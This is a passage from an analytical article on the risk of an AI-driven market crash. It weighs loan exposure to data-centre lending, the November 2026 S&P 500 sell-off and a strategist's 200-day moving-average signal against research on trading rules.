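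Klement's point about rich households has held up better. Spending by the top fifth of earners has grown almost twice as fast as everyone else's since the pandemic, according to figures from the rating agency Moody's in Fortune (2026). This makes a deep recession more likely, but not a banking crisis. House prices would probably have to fall too for the outcome to be worse than 2008. RSM estimates that people cut their spending by 5.15 cents for each dollar of housing wealth they lose, more than four times its figure for shares. Banks also lend far more against houses than against data centres.

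The Bank of England's concern is closer to what happened in the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2025, Young reports, it warned that debt was funding a growing share of the AI boom. It said a sharp fall in AI companies' value could amplify losses in credit markets as well as share markets, though it did not predict a crisis.

### Who holds the loans, and how much they owe

Loan losses do more damage to a lender that has borrowed more of the money it lends. If a pension fund that lends only its members' money loses 5% of its loans, it is 5% poorer. With the same 5% loss, a private credit fund that has borrowed half of what it lends loses 10% of its investors' money, and the bank in the earlier example loses more than 60% of its capital.

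Perkins estimates that banks will hold the largest share of the $2.1 trillion. If they bore the same share of the highest loss above, $555 billion, they would lose about $240 billion. American banks have more than $2 trillion of capital and foreign banks would bear some of the loss, so the banking system as a whole could absorb it. A few banks with large AI loans might still fail.

Private credit funds look safer because many of their investors cannot withdraw money at short notice. But the funds borrow from banks, and insurers buy bonds and invest in the funds, so losses can spread to both banks and insurers. Baker expects that only a crash will show who bears them. This uncertainty is the best reason to take the Bank of England's warning seriously even if Perkins's total is right.

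The other safeguard is lower interest rates. According to NBER's *Why Does the Federal Reserve React to Market Downturns?*, since 1994 a 10% fall in share prices has on average predicted a cut of 0.32 percentage points at the Fed's next meeting. The S&P 500 fell into a correction on November 20, as NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) reported, but traders still expect the Fed to raise rates in December. High inflation has at least weakened the Fed's usual response.

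The Fed also has less room to cut rates than it had before the last two long slumps. Its rate is at most 4%, compared with 6.5% in 2000 and 5.25% in 2007. That is plenty for the three or four cuts in Bloomberg's model, and a recession would slow inflation. But if an oil shock kept prices rising, the Fed might wait months to cut while borrowers such as Oracle and the neoclouds had to refinance at high rates. More of them would default, and lenders would lose more than Perkins expects.

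## The November 2026 sell-off and Klement's warning signal

The S&P 500 fell below its 200-day moving average on November 17, six weeks after Klement's forecast. He had told clients to turn fully defensive when this happened, and within three days he did so himself. But politics and a scandal at Nvidia did more to set off the fall than the debt costs, inflation and weak cash flow he had stressed. Most earlier falls below the average did not lead to a crash.

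### From the record to a correction

The index set its record, about 7,817, on October 6, the day after Panmure Liberum published the forecast.

| Date | Event | S&P 500 close | Below the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Record | about 7,817 | |
| November 5 | Rout after the midterm elections | 7,353.73 | 5.9% |
| November 13 | Partial recovery | 7,561.67 | 3.3% |
| November 18 | Second close below the 200-day average | 7,323.63 | 6.3% |
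| November 19 | Anthropic's first day of trading | 7,175.83 | 8.2% |
| November 20 | Lowest close | 6,910.39 | 11.6% |
| November 30 | End of the month | 7,344.73 | 6.0% |
| December 3 | Highest close since the low | 7,405.98 | 5.3% |
| December 4 | Renewed fall in AI shares | 7,297.07 | 6.7% |

Some of these closes are calculated from the point changes in daily market reports. Live tickers can differ slightly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026) gives 7,301.65 for December 4, apparently a 4 p.m. reading taken before closing prices were final.

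Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. NPR reports that they had promised tougher regulation of AI and slower data-centre building. They also won the governorship of Texas, where much of the building is taking place. Investors seemed to welcome the result at first. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 3% the next day and the S&P 500 closed within 2% of its record, although many technology shares fell.

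On November 5 the S&P 500 dropped 4.4%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025. Chipmakers and companies that equip data centres lost the most, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chipmaker AMD fell 17.3%, Nvidia 9.3% and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, 7.5%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost 2% to 4%.

UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If companies had planned to add 25% more capacity in 2028 than in 2027, losing 30% of the planned 2028 additions would leave them adding 12.5% less than in 2027 (1.25 × 0.70 = 0.875). Chipmakers' shares can fall years before such a decline, because their prices depend on expected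 sales.

The index recovered part of this loss, but from November 12 it fell for six trading days in a row, its longest losing run since 2024, and dropped below its 200-day average. On the last day, more than 90% of the companies in the index fell, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), so the selling had spread well beyond AI.

Anthropic went public that day, and some investors hoped its listing would revive the AI trade. It sold its shares at $83, and the price briefly reached $115.10 before closing near $97. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the shares fell 8.5% to $88.91 on November 20. Anyone who had bought at the high had lost 23% in about a day. The S&P 500 fell 3.7% on November 20, bringing its loss for the week to 8.6% and putting it in a correction.

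### Nvidia loses and regains its chief executive

Reports disagreed about whether Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, had left the company. He resigned and then came back eleven days later.

On October 29, The New York Times reported that Huang had had an affair with a Chinese businesswoman who worked for an Nvidia customer, according to Steele (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals*. NPR says some people believe she was spying for China. On November 12, NVIDIA announced that Huang had resigned, effective immediately, and that Colette Kress, its finance chief, would run the company temporarily. On November 23, NVIDIA announced that its board had voted unanimously to bring him back after hearing from senior US officials. The board said his return posed no national security risk, but its investigation continues. Days earlier, its chair had said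 the board "does not intend" to reinstate him, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

While Huang was away, Nvidia reported strong results and raised its forecast for 2027 revenue, but its shares kept falling. On November 20, Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining possible problems in Nvidia's accounts. The shares fell 14% that day, leaving them 47.5% below their October 6 level.

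Nvidia's fall accounted for perhaps a third of the index's decline. The company was worth about $5.7 trillion at its peak. If all the companies in the S&P 500 were together worth about $70 trillion, Nvidia made up roughly 8% of the index, and its 47.5% fall caused nearly 4 points of the index's 11.6% fall (0.08 × 47.5 = 3.8). The rest of the index fell by about 8.5%.

Huang's return set off a rally, and by the close on November 24 the index was 4.2% above its low. The next day it fell as much as 3.2% but closed only 0.3% lower, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). The index gained 5.6% for the week, the best week for American shares in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped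 15.9% on November 30.

On December 1 the technology analyst Luke Lango said sellers were "running out of ammunition", according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Three days later Nvidia fell another 7.8%. A news report had said the company would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and senators had questioned Huang the day before about Nvidia chips that may have reached China illegally. News that OpenAI's revenue was well below plan added to the selling. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

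At its low on November 20, the S&P 500 had fallen about a third of the way from its record high to Klement's target of 5,000. By December 4 it had recovered some of that loss and was less than a fifth of the way down. It would have to fall another 31.5% to reach 5,000.

### Where Klement told clients to hide

Young published an account of Panmure Liberum's defensive note at 14:20 London time on November 20, ten minutes before the New York market opened. Clients who acted at once could have avoided most of that day's 3.7% fall.

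Klement and Reis named ten British shares and ranked the drugmakers GSK and AstraZeneca and the consumer-goods company Unilever as the best protection. The list also includes Diageo, Haleon and Reckitt Benckiser, whose customers keep buying drinks, medicines and cleaning products in a recession. These are sensible choices for a fund that has to hold shares.

Three other choices, Experian, Sage and Relx, are riskier. They sell data and software, and their shares had fallen because investors feared they would lose customers to AI. Klement and Reis expect the shares to rise when the AI bubble bursts. That would make sense if the bubble bursts because AI does not work well enough. But if it bursts because companies have built too many data centres, AI would become cheaper to use, and the three companies could face even more competition.

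The note called British shares "the best hiding place", but investors in them would still lose money under Klement's October forecast. His bank also has a commercial interest in promoting them.

Daily moves in US shares give an early test of the defensive choice. Consumer staples are everyday goods such as food and soap. The figures for November 20 and December 4 come from two 2026 articles by 24/7 Wall St., *US stocks are sharply lower; Technology leads the decline* and *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally*.

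| Day | S&P 500 | Technology | Health care | Consumer staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 20 | −3.7% | −7.3% | −0.1% | +0.7% |
| December 1 | +0.8% | +1.7% | −1.5% | −1.0% |
| December 4 | −1.5% | −3.8% | +1.6% | +1.0% |

Defensive shares held up when AI shares fell and lost money when AI shares recovered. Klement's advice therefore protects clients from a crash in AI shares but would leave them behind if the boom resumed. Three days cannot show how well the advice would work over a year, and American sectors are only a rough guide to ten British companies.

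### Klement's causes and the reported ones

The cost of debt is the easiest of Klement's three causes to find in reports of the sell-off, but it mainly hurt the weakest borrowers. Reuters reports that CoreWeave's credit default spread, the yearly price of insuring its debt against default, reached a record on November 5. At a spread of 8%, for example, insuring $10 million of debt costs $800,000 a year. A new lender to CoreWeave would want roughly the spread on top of what a safe bond pays. By November 5, shares of CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, had fallen by at least half since October 6.

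There is evidence that lenders were worried about CoreWeave, but not that they had become wary of companies in general. Government bond yields also give Klement's argument little support. The 10-year yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on November 5, when shares plunged. By December 2 it had risen to 5.08%, yet the S&P 500 was slightly higher than on November 5. Still, the Fed's September rate increase had made neoclouds more vulnerable by the time the election gave investors a reason to sell.

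Inflation was a worry throughout, but none of the biggest falls followed bad inflation news. On November 25, a report raised new fears about inflation, yet the index recovered almost all of its early losses that day.

Weak cash flow had already hurt Alphabet's shares in late October, but it had little visible effect in November. The hyperscalers fell much less than their suppliers on November 5, when they should have led the fall if investors had mainly feared that they would run out of cash. Limits on data centres would produce that pattern. A hyperscaler that cannot get permission to build keeps its cash, and its existing data centres become more valuable because computing power stays scarce, while Nvidia, AMD and GE Vernova lose sales.

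Lower interest rates would help a neocloud with expensive debt, but not with political obstacles to getting a building permit. Most data centres already under construction can probably go ahead, so new limits would do more harm in 2028, after Klement's target date, than in 2027.

The sell-off fits Perkins's list of six possible triggers better than Klement's account. Three of Perkins's triggers had appeared by December 4: a political or security backlash, credit trouble and disappointing revenue. Perkins also warned that stock-market listings would expose the AI laboratories' finances, but Anthropic's shares ended their second day above the offer price even though the company had published its accounts before listing.

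The SEC's inquiry and the late accounts could matter much more than Huang's private life, which has no bearing on whether customers will pay for AI. Nvidia's reported sales are among the best evidence that demand for AI chips is real. If the SEC found serious errors in them, investors would have to reconsider the profits of the whole AI trade. If it found none, part of the November fall would look like a mistake.

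Klement can fairly reply that nobody predicts the exact trigger of a crash, and that a market this expensive could fall on any bad news. That supports his view that shares are vulnerable, but it supports his timing less, because he based the date on the hyperscalers running out of cash while debt became expensive.

### How the signal works

The 200-day average reacts slowly because each new close counts for only 1/200 of it. If an index rises by 4 points a day, its average equals its level about 100 trading days earlier, so the index has to fall by about 400 points to cross it. In November the S&P 500 had lost about 6% by the time it fell below its average.

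An investor who follows the rule therefore always misses the top, but this matters little if the fall is large. A drop to 5,000 from the November 18 close of 7,323.63 would be another 32%.

The rule's main drawback is false alarms. Every slow, deep fall takes the index below its average, but so do many small ones. When the index is close to the average, an ordinary day's trading can carry it across in either direction. Investors who follow the rule then repeatedly sell after a fall and buy back after a rise.

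This probably happened in early December. According to 财联社's *标普500指数快速跌破关键均线后 技术派关注哪些止跌信号？* (2026), a Chinese report on the signal, the index closed below its average on November 17 for the first time since April. So the average was no higher than 7,353.73 on November 5 and must have been above 7,323.63 on November 18. It was rising by about two points a day, because closes of around 7,350 were replacing closes of around 6,900 from early in the year. By early December it was therefore between about 7,330 and 7,400.

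The index closed just above 7,400 on each of the first three days of December, and at 7,297.07 on the fourth. It had probably risen back above its average and then fallen below it again. An investor who sold on November 18, bought back on December 1 and sold again on December 4 would have lost about 1.4%, compared with 0.4% for one who held throughout.

Klement did not have to follow the rule so literally, and he was moving clients into other shares rather than cash. But the press accounts include no signal from him for moving back. Without one, clients cannot tell how long to stay defensive if the crash does not come.

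### What followed earlier breaks

Andrew Thrasher, a portfolio manager at Financial Enhancement Group, counted earlier cases in which the index fell below its 200-day average and stayed there for several days. According to 财联社, November's drop was the 22nd such case since 2005. The index was higher 10 trading days later in 62% of the earlier cases (13 of 21) and 21 trading days later in 71% (15 of 21).

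The S&P 500 rises in about 65% of all months, so the 71% rate after the signal is little reason to buy. The difference is only about one case in 21. If the cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%.

Thrasher's percentages also leave out the size of the gains and losses. If 15 cases gained 3% and the other six lost 10%, an investor would have made money 71% of the time but lost 0.7% on average. And 21 trading days is only a month, while Klement's forecast runs to the end of 2027.

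The latest case has so far matched the majority. On November 19, the index closed below its average for the third day running, at 7,175.83. Ten trading days later, on December 4, it was 1.7% higher, despite a one-day fall of 3.7% in between.

Over a longer period, a strategist who picks only a few examples can prove almost anything. All the dates in this table are real cases of the index falling below its 200-day average:

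| Date | S&P 500, about | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | 1,436 | −27% |
| December 2007 | 1,476 | −41% |
| January 2022 | 4,398 | −10% |
| June 2016 | 2,001 | +21% |
| October 2018 | 2,728 | +9% |
| October 2023 | 4,224 | +39% |

The first three average a loss of 26%, and the last three average a gain of 23%. A bearish strategist could choose 2000 and 2007 as the right comparisons because shares were expensive and companies had borrowed heavily. An optimist could choose 2018 and 2023 because profits went on to grow. Either argument may be reasonable, but three cases add almost no support for it, because the strategist chose them already knowing how each one ended.

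Technical analysts also drew different conclusions from the same market data in November. The relative strength index, which compares the size of recent gains and losses, had fallen to 31, just above the 30 at which many traders expect a rebound. Mark Newton of Fundstrat thought the market was close to a low and might reach it on November 20. He was right about the day, but the stock index closed well below both levels where he had expected buyers to appear.

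Investors would do better to use the signal to adjust their estimate of the chance of a crash. In an invented example, an investor in October sees a 15% chance that the index will fall to 5,000 within a year. The index breaks its average in every year with such a fall and in 60% of years without one. Out of 100 such years, 15 would have both a break and a crash, and 51 would have a break but no crash. After a break, the chance of a crash is 15 ÷ 66, or 23%. A signal that appears in every crash can therefore still be a false alarm most of the time.

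### Does the rule pay after costs?

In 1992 the economists William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron tested 26 simple trading rules, most of them based on moving averages, on the Dow Jones average from 1897 to 1986. Returns were much higher after buy signals than after sell signals. This was surprising because many economists had thought past prices were useless for predicting future ones.

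Later research was less encouraging. In 1998 Hendrik Bessembinder and Kalok Chan calculated the trading cost at which such rules stopped being profitable. It was 0.39% of the value of each trade over their whole period, but only 0.22% after 1975, close to the actual cost of trading then. Trading large American shares is far cheaper now, though taxes on gains can easily exceed 0.22%. In 1999 Ryan Sullivan, Allan Timmermann and Halbert White tested nearly 8,000 rules, to allow for the chance that some would look good by luck. The rule that worked best up to 1986 lost its advantage over the following ten years.

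The evidence that such rules limit large losses is better. Mebane Faber, a fund manager, tested a ten-month average, which is similar to the 200-day one, on American shares since 1900. He reported in 2007 that an investor using it would have lost about 50% at worst, compared with more than 80% for one who always held shares, and would have earned slightly more. He left out taxes and trading costs.

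Two past signals show how this protection works and what it costs. In late December 2007 the S&P 500 fell below its average at about 1,476 and did not close above it again until June 2009, at about 943. An investor who sold and bought back on those dates got the same shares for 36% less than the sale price. In March 2025 the index fell below its average at 5,615, briefly rose above it later that month, fell below it again, and recovered for good in May at 5,844. An investor who followed every signal ended up about 5% behind one who did nothing, before interest on the cash.

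At those rates, one alarm like 2007's makes up for about eight like those of 2025. That can be a reasonable trade-off for a fund manager who could not survive a 36% loss, but it is a poor one for an investor who can wait several years for prices to recover, unless crashes are about to become more frequent than they have been since 2005.
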